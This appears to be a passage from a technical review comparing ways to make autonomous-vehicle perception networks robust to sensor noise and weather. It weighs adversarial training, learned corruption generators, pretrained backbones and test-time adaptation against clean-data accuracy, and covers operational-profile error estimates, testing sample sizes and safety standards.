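Gaussian noise is easy to generate from a formula, but snow on a traffic sign is not. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a generator G that takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers δ and returns the same scene under different conditions. The generator learns from unlabelled images, some with snow and some without. The classifier then trains on

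$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, G(x,\delta), y)\right]$$

This is Mądry's formula with x + δ replaced by G(x, δ), so the search for the worst case is over kinds of snow instead of changes to individual pixels. Training can use a random δ, the worst of several random δs, or a δ found by following the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.

Robey and colleagues tested this on CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images with five levels of each degradation. They trained the generator on clean and level 2 images, then tested the classifiers at level 5. Training on the worst of ten random choices gave 70.7% accuracy in snow, compared with 61.8% for adversarial training and 60.9% for ordinary training. In rain the figures were 74.8%, 60.5% and 66.9%. Adversarial and ordinary training also used labelled level 2 images, which, if anything, favoured them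 in the comparison.

Some of the paper's other comparisons are less convincing. On ImageNet-C, AugMix was about 1% accurate under the snow, contrast and brightness corruptions, below the 2% expected from guessing among the 50 classes. The AugMix baseline probably failed to train properly.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, repeated the traffic-sign comparison in January 2026 and added measurements of calibration and training time. They trained each network five times. These are the average accuracies at level 5, in percent, for classifiers whose generated training images were also at level 5:

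| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | under 70 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial | under 70 | 54.0 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 |
| Generator, random δ | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Generator, worst of ten | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Generator, gradient search | 75.8 | 62.8 |

The generator also made confidence more accurate. Calibration error at level 5 was around 20% with the generator in both kinds of weather, compared with more than 30% for ordinary and adversarial training.

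Oddly, training on milder rain worked better in the heaviest rain. With generated images at level 2, gradient search reached 70.2% accuracy and random choice 66.1%. This was the only statistically significant difference between the two methods in the researchers' four comparisons, which covered accuracy and calibration in snow and rain. Searching for the worst case therefore seems to matter less than training on realistic images.

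Random choice took longer than adversarial training because each new image requires a pass through the generator. This outweighed the time saved by creating only one new image per example, where the attack needs ten gradient steps. Gradient search took the longest. None of these methods slows the finished classifier.

The evidence is still narrow. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used one dataset, two corruptions, a small network and images of 32 by 32 pixels. They tested snow and rain, not sensor noise. Their adversarial training used only an l-infinity radius of 8/255, which was too large for the best results on CIFAR-10-C. For sensor noise, engineers could use the Poisson-Gaussian formula as G instead of learning a generator, with δ standing for the light level and the camera's gain.

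### Pretrained backbones

A detector may also cope better with noise if its backbone has already learned from a very large and varied collection of images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, replaced the backbone of Faster R-CNN with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer. They kept DINOv2's parameters fixed and trained the rest of the detector on clean Cityscapes images. They also tested their own method, Cauvis, which adds small trainable modules to each layer of the backbone. Their mAP scores on Cityscapes-C were:

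| Detector | Clean data | Three noise types | Fog | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 42.2 | 0.9 | 29.8 | 15.4 |
| OA-DG (training on altered images) | 43.4 | 9.1 | 38.4 | 21.8 |
| DINOv2 backbone | 44.0 | 14.8 | 39.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2 with Cauvis | 54.6 | 17.3 | 48.8 | 35.6 |

The DINOv2 backbone raised mAP by 13.9 points in noise but only 1.8 points on clean data, so a general improvement can't explain the gain in noise. Even so, the detector kept only a third of its clean mAP in noise, compared with 90% in fog. Cauvis raised mAP by 2.5 points in noise and 10.6 points on clean data.

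On BDD100K-C, a corrupted version of a more varied driving dataset, the DINOv2 detector had an mAP of 53.2 on clean data and 33.6 on noisy data. Li and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary backbone on this dataset, so the size of the gain is unknown. The experiments also don't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the backbone's size, and they don't test adversarial attacks. Li and colleagues don't report running times either, and a large transformer may be too slow for a vehicle's computer.

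Newer methods keep raising the scores. *GIFT* (2026), from October, reports 43.5 on Cityscapes-C, averaged over all corruptions, compared with 35.6 for Cauvis. The improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks, because *GIFT* describes both figures as averages over five severity levels, while Li and colleagues label theirs as level 5 alone.

A backbone designed for robustness doesn't guarantee good detection in noise. In *Differences in Detection* (2026), a Mask R-CNN detector with one such backbone, FAN, did much worse on COCO images with medium Gaussian noise than on clean ones, though it also found some objects in the noisy images that it had missed in the clean ones.

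Removing noise from the image before detection would avoid retraining the detector, but there is little evidence that this reduces errors. The denoiser in Chiang and colleagues' smoothing experiment helped greatly, but only against synthetic Gaussian noise.

### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation updates a detector during use, based on the unlabelled images it receives. Many methods use two copies of the detector, called the teacher and the student. The teacher detects objects in a lightly altered image, and its confident detections serve as labels for training the student on a heavily altered version of the same image. The teacher's parameters then move slowly towards the student's.

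Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model*, applied this to Grounding DINO, a detector pretrained on images and text. They froze most of its parameters and adapted only small added inputs called prompts. They also stored confident detections from earlier images and used them to adjust later scores. On COCO-C, with running times on a desktop graphics card, they found:

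| Grounding DINO | mAP, three noise types | mAP, all 15 corruptions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 14.9 | 20.6 | 213 ms |
| Teacher and student | 19.9 | 24.1 | 635 ms |
| Prompts and stored detections | 21.2 | 26.0 | 694 ms |

The accuracy gain under noise is substantial, but so is the delay. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 21 metres in 694 milliseconds, compared with 6 metres in 213 milliseconds. Skipping the adaptation step on some images reduced the time to 388 milliseconds with little loss of accuracy. Another method, CTTAOD, took 144 milliseconds on Faster R-CNN, but it needs statistics from the original training data.

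Adaptation can also make a detector much worse. Recomputing the normalisation statistics from the test images lowered Faster R-CNN's average mAP on COCO-C from 15.9 to 4.7. When Gao and colleagues adapted only the image prompts of Grounding DINO without carefully choosing their starting value, its average precision in Gaussian noise on another benchmark fell from 31.8 to 0.1. Starting the prompts from the features of the first test image prevented this drop. In a vehicle, this kind of failure could develop during a drive, after the usual tests have been completed.

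The teacher's mistakes can also become training labels. Example images in *DESA-TTA* (2026) show that, after adaptation, the detector found riders it had missed in impulse noise. But on comics, plain teacher-student training made the detector report objects that weren't there. The paper's own method, which also limits how far the detector can drift from its original state, removed these false positives. The examples don't show how often either error occurs.

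Adaptation works better on corruptions it has been prepared for. *PISA* (2026) pretrains its adaptation method on three types of corruption. On COCO-C, the method raised mAP by an average of 7.65 points on those types and 2.01 on others. This approach suits sensor noise because engineers can measure it before a vehicle goes on sale.

*FACTOR* (2026) doesn't train the detector during use, so mistakes can't build up in its parameters. Instead, it runs the detector on each image and again on a copy with altered properties such as brightness, blur or noise, then compares the predictions. The second run adds computation for every image.

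### Gains and costs

The first three rows below come from the same ImageNet experiments and can be compared directly. The others use different tasks, data and scores. An empty cell means the study did not report a separate measurement.

| Method and test | Assumption about the noise | Change in noise | Change on clean data | Adversarial sensitivity | Training and runtime cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
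| Adversarial training, ImageNet-C | Resistance to small perturbations carries over | −9.4 points accuracy | −14.7 points | Much lower | Runtime unchanged |
| Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, ImageNet-C | Gaussian noise is a good substitute | +31.3 points accuracy | −0.2 points | Somewhat lower | 30 to 90 passes through the data; runtime unchanged |
| Adversarial noise, ImageNet-C | Independent between pixels, fixed total size | +38.3 points accuracy | −0.1 points | Somewhat lower | 80 passes, plus training the generator; runtime unchanged |
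| Worst severity levels, steering | Similar to one of nine simple corruptions, or a mixture | | −2.6 to +20.3 points mean accuracy | | Short training; extra frequency branch at runtime |
| Learned generator, traffic signs | Example images of the condition are available | | | | Slower training than adversarial; runtime unchanged |
| DINOv2 backbone, Cityscapes-C | None specific to noise | +13.9 points mAP | +1.8 points | | |
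| Prompts and stored detections, COCO-C | Recent images help with the next ones | +6.3 points mAP | | | No retraining beforehand; 694 ms per image instead of 213 |

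## Would the total error rate on the road fall?

Adversarial training lowers the total error rate only if it prevents more errors on noisy input than it adds on clean input. Nobody has published the figures needed to determine this for a vehicle. Based on scores from small image classifiers, the errors prevented and added would balance when about one image in twenty is noisy. In most robot experiments, adversarial training made the robot perform worse on unattacked input.

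### Weighing each kind of input

Suppose engineers sort everything a vehicle's cameras record into kinds, such as clear daylight, noisy night scenes and fog. If kind k makes up a share p_k of the input, and the system errs on a share e_k of that kind, the runtime error rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

The shares p_k form the operational profile, which depends on where and when the vehicle drives. Adversarial training changes the error rates e_k. Switching to the same adversarially trained network could therefore lower the total error rate for a fleet that works at night and raise it for one that works by day.

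With just two kinds, clean and corrupted, the sum is easy to solve. If adversarial training costs c percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gains g on corrupted ones, it pays once the corrupted share exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, l2 adversarial training lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on clean images and raised it by 8.8 points on corrupted ones, so the threshold share of corrupted images is 14.6%. On ImageNet-100, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raised corrupted accuracy by 0.9, which gives a threshold of 25%. These figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for a vehicle, because a vehicle's input is not an equal mix of 15 synthetic corruptions. The ImageNet-100 threshold is also very uncertain because the loss on clean images is small. If the true loss were 0.1 points, the threshold would be 10%, and if it were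 0.5 points, the threshold would be 36%.

The CIFAR-10 threshold is much lower when noise is the only corruption. The gain averaged over Gaussian, shot and impulse noise was 28.7 points, so adversarial training reduces the total error rate once about 5% of images are noisy. Fog raises the threshold because the same network lost 11 points on foggy images. If a tenth of the images are foggy, more than 8% must be noisy for the total error rate to fall.

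Beating ordinary training is not enough if another method does better still. The next table applies the formula to four of the networks in that study, for input that is partly clean and partly noisy. It gives total error rates in percent:

| Training | 1% noisy | 5% noisy | 10% noisy | 20% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.3 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| l2 adversarial | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
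| AdvProp | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

Plain adversarial training doesn't have the lowest total error rate at any share of noise. Ordinary training has the lowest when the share is below 1.6%, AdvProp from there to about 10%, and Gaussian noise training above that. AdvProp's success, like Det-AdvProp's, may not come from lower adversarial sensitivity.

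Because the benchmark's noise is so strong, a vehicle's "noisy" share would consist mostly of night scenes with the gain turned up.

### Robustness scores that leave out clean errors

A robustness score can improve while the total error rate rises. *PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves resistance to random perturbations "for free". However, its main score covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so a network that misclassifies half of all clean images could still score 100%.

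Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives a rough total. (It slightly overstates the errors, because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.) For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to the stated size on a scale from 0 to 1, the total error rates in percent are:

| Training | No noise | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 | 7.4 | 27.7 | 55.4 |
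| Uniform noise | 5.8 | 6.7 | 14.4 | 33.6 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 16.2 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 12.5 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 17.1 |

(KL-PGD looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities, instead of the one that gives the highest loss.)

At a noise level of 0.03, or about 8 colour steps, the PGD-trained network has a better robustness score than the ordinary network, 99.6% against 97.6%, but makes more than twice as many errors. Its error rate hardly depends on the noise because it makes most of its errors even without noise. At 0.08 it makes fewer errors than the ordinary network, but the total error rate would fall only if noise that strong affected at least 53% of images.

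That is far above the 5% from Kireev's figures. The two studies used different kinds of noise, but the main reason for the gap is probably the training radius. PRBench's adversarially trained networks lost about 7 to 21 points of clean accuracy, while Kireev and colleagues chose a very small radius and lost 1.5 points. An engineer who wants to lower the total error rate should therefore tune the radius to the operational profile.

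### Estimating the rate from an operational profile

Three or four kinds of input make a crude profile, since error rates vary a great deal within each. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the input space into small cells instead. They define the probability of misclassification per input as

$$\lambda = \int \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ causes an error}\}\,Op(x)\,dx = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

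where Op(x) is the probability density of meeting input x in use, Op_i is the total probability of cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The method has five steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have a single correct label.
2. Estimate each Op_i from recorded data with kernel density estimation, which replaces every data point with a small bump and adds up the bumps.
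3. Give each cell the label of the examples inside it. For an empty cell, take the network's own majority answer. For a cell with conflicting labels, set the error rate to 100%.
4. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the errors.
5. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability, add up the results, and use the variances to compute an upper confidence bound.

Step 4 measures robustness by comparing predictions with the correct labels. This matters because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a classifier that labels every input "dog" is perfectly robust but useless. Step 2 needs no labels, which suits a fleet that records far more driving than anyone could annotate.

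The method needs six assumptions:

- The estimates for different cells are independent of one another.
- A minimum distance between classes exists, and the data are sufficient to estimate it.
- The recorded data are a random sample of actual use.
- Every cell smaller than that distance has one correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs within a cell are uniformly distributed.

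Zhao and colleagues concede that the third often fails, because developers tend to collect balanced training data instead of typical data. The fifth is more worrying for safety. If a network consistently misreads some unusual kind of pedestrian, and no labelled example falls in those cells, the method will count the wrong answer as correct and report almost no errors.

In the sixth assumption, Zhao and colleagues expect very similar inputs to differ only by noise, which they think a uniform distribution can represent. For a camera, engineers could instead sample sensor noise from the Poisson-Gaussian model. Each λ_i would then be an error rate under realistic noise, and the profile would record how often each scene and light level occurs.

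In a two-dimensional example with 62,500 cells, the unweighted average error rate was 0.30%, more than a third below the 0.49% average weighted by the profile. The weighted rate was higher because the data were densest near the boundary between the classes, where most errors occurred.

Images are much harder. Dividing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values into 250 intervals, as in the two-dimensional example, would produce more than 10^7000 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each image to 16 numbers and examined only the 23,000 most probable cells, which takes about 43 hours at 6.74 seconds per cell. They left out the confidence bound.

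The results also disagree with ordinary testing:

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

If the data really are a random sample of actual use, the test error estimates the same quantity directly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gaps to how robust each network is around its data points. But the gaps reach a factor of nearly four and occur in both directions, which suggests that the method is not yet accurate enough to detect a modest change after retraining.

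It is still a better starting point than accuracy under attack. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and warn that averages of worst-case robustness are often misleading for a whole network. A network gets a perfect score on such a test only if it withstands every perturbation of every input, which almost never happens.

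### Adversarially trained robots

Robot experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can count the robot's mistakes. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a wheeled robot that follows a person (*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, 2021). One network watches for hand gestures that switch the robot on or off, and another maps each LiDAR scan to one of seven movements.

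They adversarially trained the gesture network at radii of 0, 1 and 2 colour steps, and ran the robot through seven scenarios with each version:

| Training radius | Accuracy on clean images | Unwanted switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

At a perturbation radius of 1, the error rate on clean images rose from 1.6% to 7.2%, but the robot wrongly switched on or off no more often than before. This may be partly because the count left out errors that had no effect, such as an "on" signal when the robot was already on. At a radius of 2, errors appeared in every scenario, though people can't see perturbations of that size.

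For the LiDAR network, the team used a stricter method related to adversarial training. It guarantees that the network never drives forward in response to any scan in a given set, such as every scan with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres ahead. The ordinarily trained network completed all seven scenarios, while networks with the guarantee completed five, four and none as the rules became stricter. But an attack could make the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it.

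Lechner and colleagues distinguish three types of error. A transient error affects an isolated input, while the network handles nearby inputs correctly. A systematic error affects all inputs. A conditional error affects one region of inputs, while performance elsewhere stays acceptable. In their tests, the gesture network's errors were transient and spread across scenarios. The LiDAR network's errors were conditional. At the two milder levels, it failed only while driving forward, close to the situations that the rules covered.

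They also offer a proof that such training tends to cause conditional errors. Under their assumptions, the expected loss is no higher inside the protected regions than outside them. The proof compares two regions for the same network, so it doesn't establish that the loss outside is higher than it would be with ordinary training, and the evidence for that comes from the robot.

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) asked in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* whether newer techniques had solved the problem. They tested 456 models on the earlier gesture and LiDAR navigation tasks and on driving. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions and adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's parameters during training.

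In the driving task, a network estimates the road's curvature from a camera image and steers a simulated car. The training images came from a human driver in summer and winter. For every network and training radius, the researchers ran 200 simulations in those seasons and 200 with images collected in autumn and at night, and counted how often the car left the road.

Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No network trained adversarially at the larger radii drove safely. Adversarial training harmed larger networks and the vision transformer less, but it still harmed them. It made every architecture worse at night and especially in autumn.

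The night runs are the closest these experiments come to testing sensor noise on the road. Images taken in the dark presumably contain real noise, but low contrast and unfamiliar lighting could have hidden any benefit from reduced adversarial sensitivity. Neither study tested noise separately, and in both, "robustness" means resistance to attack.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude. Taken literally, this does not fit their gesture results, where ResNet50 trained at a radius of 4 gained about 75 points of accuracy under attack and lost 25 on new clean images. The conclusion makes more sense if it compares the clean loss with the few points that the newer techniques recover.

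The break-even formula gives a clearer reason for their pessimism. With those figures, the training would lower the robot's total error rate only if attacks made up more than about a quarter of its input, and few robots are attacked that often. The threshold is approximate because the two accuracies come from different sets of images.

The largest vision transformer tested was an encouraging exception, as adversarial training apparently did not reduce its accuracy. It scored 85.9% on new gesture images after ordinary training and 89.9% after adversarial training at a radius of 1. With weight perturbation and a radius of 8, it scored 88.9% on new images and 89.7% under attack. However, results varied by several points between training runs, and a much smaller transformer with ordinary training did better than either adversarially trained version, at 94.1%.

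### End-to-end driving models

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results for UniAD and VAD, two large models that go from camera images to a planned path. UniAD has modules for tracking, mapping, predicting motion, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning. An attack that raises one module's loss may barely change the final plan, so the method perturbs the input to each module and chooses each perturbation to raise the total loss. It also adjusts the weight of each module's loss during training according to how fast that loss has been falling.

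The researchers measured planning error as the average distance between the planned and the actual path over the next three seconds. On clean nuScenes data, the new method raised UniAD's error from 1.08 to 1.28 metres and VAD's from 0.73 to 1.08. Four other, more standard forms of adversarial training raised UniAD's error more, to between 1.38 and 1.46 metres. Under the strongest attack in the main tests, the new method lowered UniAD's error from 2.55 to 1.78 metres.

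They then tested six natural corruptions: low contrast, frost, snow, spatter, Gaussian noise and shot noise. Planning error fell by an average of 0.15 metres on these, but rose by 0.20 metres on clean data. If the 0.15 metres is the gain over the ordinary UniAD, more than 57% of frames would have to be corrupted for the average error to fall.

The paper's abstract links its tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, with better resilience to natural corruption. But the reported CARLA scores cover only clean conditions and attacks. These are closed-loop tests, in which the model's decisions determine what it sees next, whereas the corruption tests scored planned paths on recorded data. CARLA's driving score, which *AD$^2$* (2026) also uses, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. A model that finishes 80% of a route and commits one infraction with a coefficient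 of 0.5 therefore scores 40. The results were:

| Model | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

The retrained VAD regained most of the score it had lost to the attack, though the paper's text gives its score as 26.87, which would mean almost no recovery. The attack made little difference to UniAD. The paper gives no CARLA score for the retrained models without an attack, so it lacks the comparison that matters most for everyday driving.

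These results are therefore compatible with Lechner's. His teams mostly trained fairly small networks with attacks on the input, and counted failures without an attack. Tianyuan Zhang's team briefly fine-tuned large pretrained models with perturbations throughout the model, and measured driving performance under attack. Both found that performance on clean data got worse, and neither ran a closed-loop test with sensor noise alone. Zhang and colleagues list tests on real vehicles as future work.

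### From wrong frames to dangerous situations

Even a reliable per-frame error rate would not measure danger. A vehicle's tracker usually keeps a pedestrian on its list for a few frames after the detector loses them, so a single missed frame usually has no effect, but a long run of missed frames can make the vehicle drive on as if the road were clear.

Suppose a tracker drops a pedestrian after five missed frames in a row. Detector A misses every pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently from frame to frame. Detector B never detects 2% of pedestrians, perhaps because they are in wheelchairs or carrying something large, and never misses the others. In any given five frames:

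| Detector | Frames with a miss | Chance of missing all five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.001% |
| B | 2% | 2% |

B has one-fifth of A's error rate per frame, but it loses pedestrians 2,000 times as often.

How long misses last could count against adversarial training even where it lowers the total error rate. Photon noise changes with every frame, so the misses it causes are often brief, though they can last longer if there is also fixed-pattern noise or if a pedestrian is barely above the detection threshold. An error on clean data is more likely to persist because the next frame shows nearly the same scene. If adversarial training removes ten brief misses but adds a long one, the error rate per frame may fall while the risk rises. None of the studies of adversarially trained detectors described here measured how long misses last.

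The same problem affects the reliability method of Zhao and colleagues, which treats successive inputs as independent. Lechner's categories are more useful here, but they need some care because he defines a "transient" error by its neighbours among possible inputs, not by its duration. Such an error will still usually be brief, since a moving camera soon leaves a small neighbourhood of inputs. A conditional error lasts as long as the condition does.

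Other sensors can also make up for a miss. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, only 0.01% of pedestrians are missed by both. In practice their misses overlap more than this, since a distant pedestrian in heavy rain is hard for both to detect. Adversarial training can make a fusion network depend more on one sensor, which makes the other less able to make up for its misses.

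Position matters too. Missing a pedestrian on a far pavement may have no consequences, while missing one ten metres ahead may be fatal, and a false positive can cause needless braking. Engineers can include this by adding a weight h_k for the harm that an error of each kind is likely to cause:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k\, h_k$$

The weights depend on the rest of the vehicle. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of agents submitted to a public CARLA competition, recommends further study of why some agents are more robust than others.

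### How much testing a small difference takes

Road vehicles need error rates far below those of the classifiers above, and small differences between low rates are hard to measure. To compare two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of independent frames, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

frames. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If adversarial training lowers the error rate from 1.0 to 0.9 per 10,000 frames, n is about 15 million. A test set of 10,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's, would produce about one error from each model.

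The frames must also be independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If one frame every ten seconds counts as independent, 15 million frames take about 42,000 hours of driving. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day could record that in under a week. Labelling the frames is a larger task and would take 250,000 hours at one minute per frame.

Running both models on the same frames helps, because frames that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about the difference. Let b be the share of frames on which only the old model errs, and c the share on which only the new one does. The requirement becomes roughly

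$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

If the two models share 8 errors per 100,000 frames, with b at 2 and c at 1, about 2.4 million frames are enough. People also need to check only the frames on which the two outputs differ. If the models' errors hardly overlap, the comparison again needs about 15 million frames. Adversarial training may change a network enough to reduce the overlap considerably.

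Engineers can test more efficiently by measuring each e_k separately. They can collect extra night frames, where noise matters most, and then weight each e_k by how often that type of scene occurs on the road. Any error in those frequencies then carries over directly into the total error rate.

### Safety and security standards

Carmakers handle these questions under several standards. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken but its functions are inadequate for the situation, typically when a detector misses a pedestrian because of sensor noise. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. Under that standard, engineers identify possible attacks and rate how feasible and damaging each would be. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components, including their training data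 and the evidence that they are safe enough.

Under this division, a better score against attacks belongs in the security analysis and is not by itself evidence of reliability under noise. To claim adversarial training as a safety improvement under ISO 21448, a company has to show that it reduces hazardous errors in the conditions that trigger them. A security team may also adopt adversarial training to meet its own target, while the extra misses on clean data appear only in the safety team's results. The two teams therefore need to evaluate the same version of the network.

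Dong, Huang and colleagues describe how such evidence can fit into a full safety argument. Engineers first set an acceptable risk for the whole system, for example no more than that of a human operator. They then search systematically for hazards and draw a fault tree, which breaks each hazard down into the combinations of failures that would cause it. From this they derive a maximum error probability for each component, which they can compare with an estimate from the operational profile. A lasting miss that the LiDAR shares contributes far more to the probability of a hazard than a brief miss that the tracker bridges.

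Houben and colleagues expect a safety argument for a complex system to need many mechanisms, because most mechanisms address only one weakness. They also note that adversarial training images need not resemble anything a system will encounter in use. Training on them may still improve the decision boundary, but the benefit has to be shown on realistic test data.

### Missing field data

There appear to be no public fleet data linking a perception network's adversarial sensitivity to its errors on the road. Crash statistics describe the whole vehicle, including its planner, its other sensors and sometimes a human driver, and companies rarely reveal how their networks were trained or how easily an attack can change their output.

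A manufacturer could collect such data without putting anyone at risk by running extra networks in shadow mode, where they process the same sensor data as the network in control but don't affect the driving. It could run an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one trained on realistic noise side by side, have people label the disagreements, and record the light level, the camera's gain and the length of every miss. That would supply the operational profile and the error rates for the sum at the start of this section.
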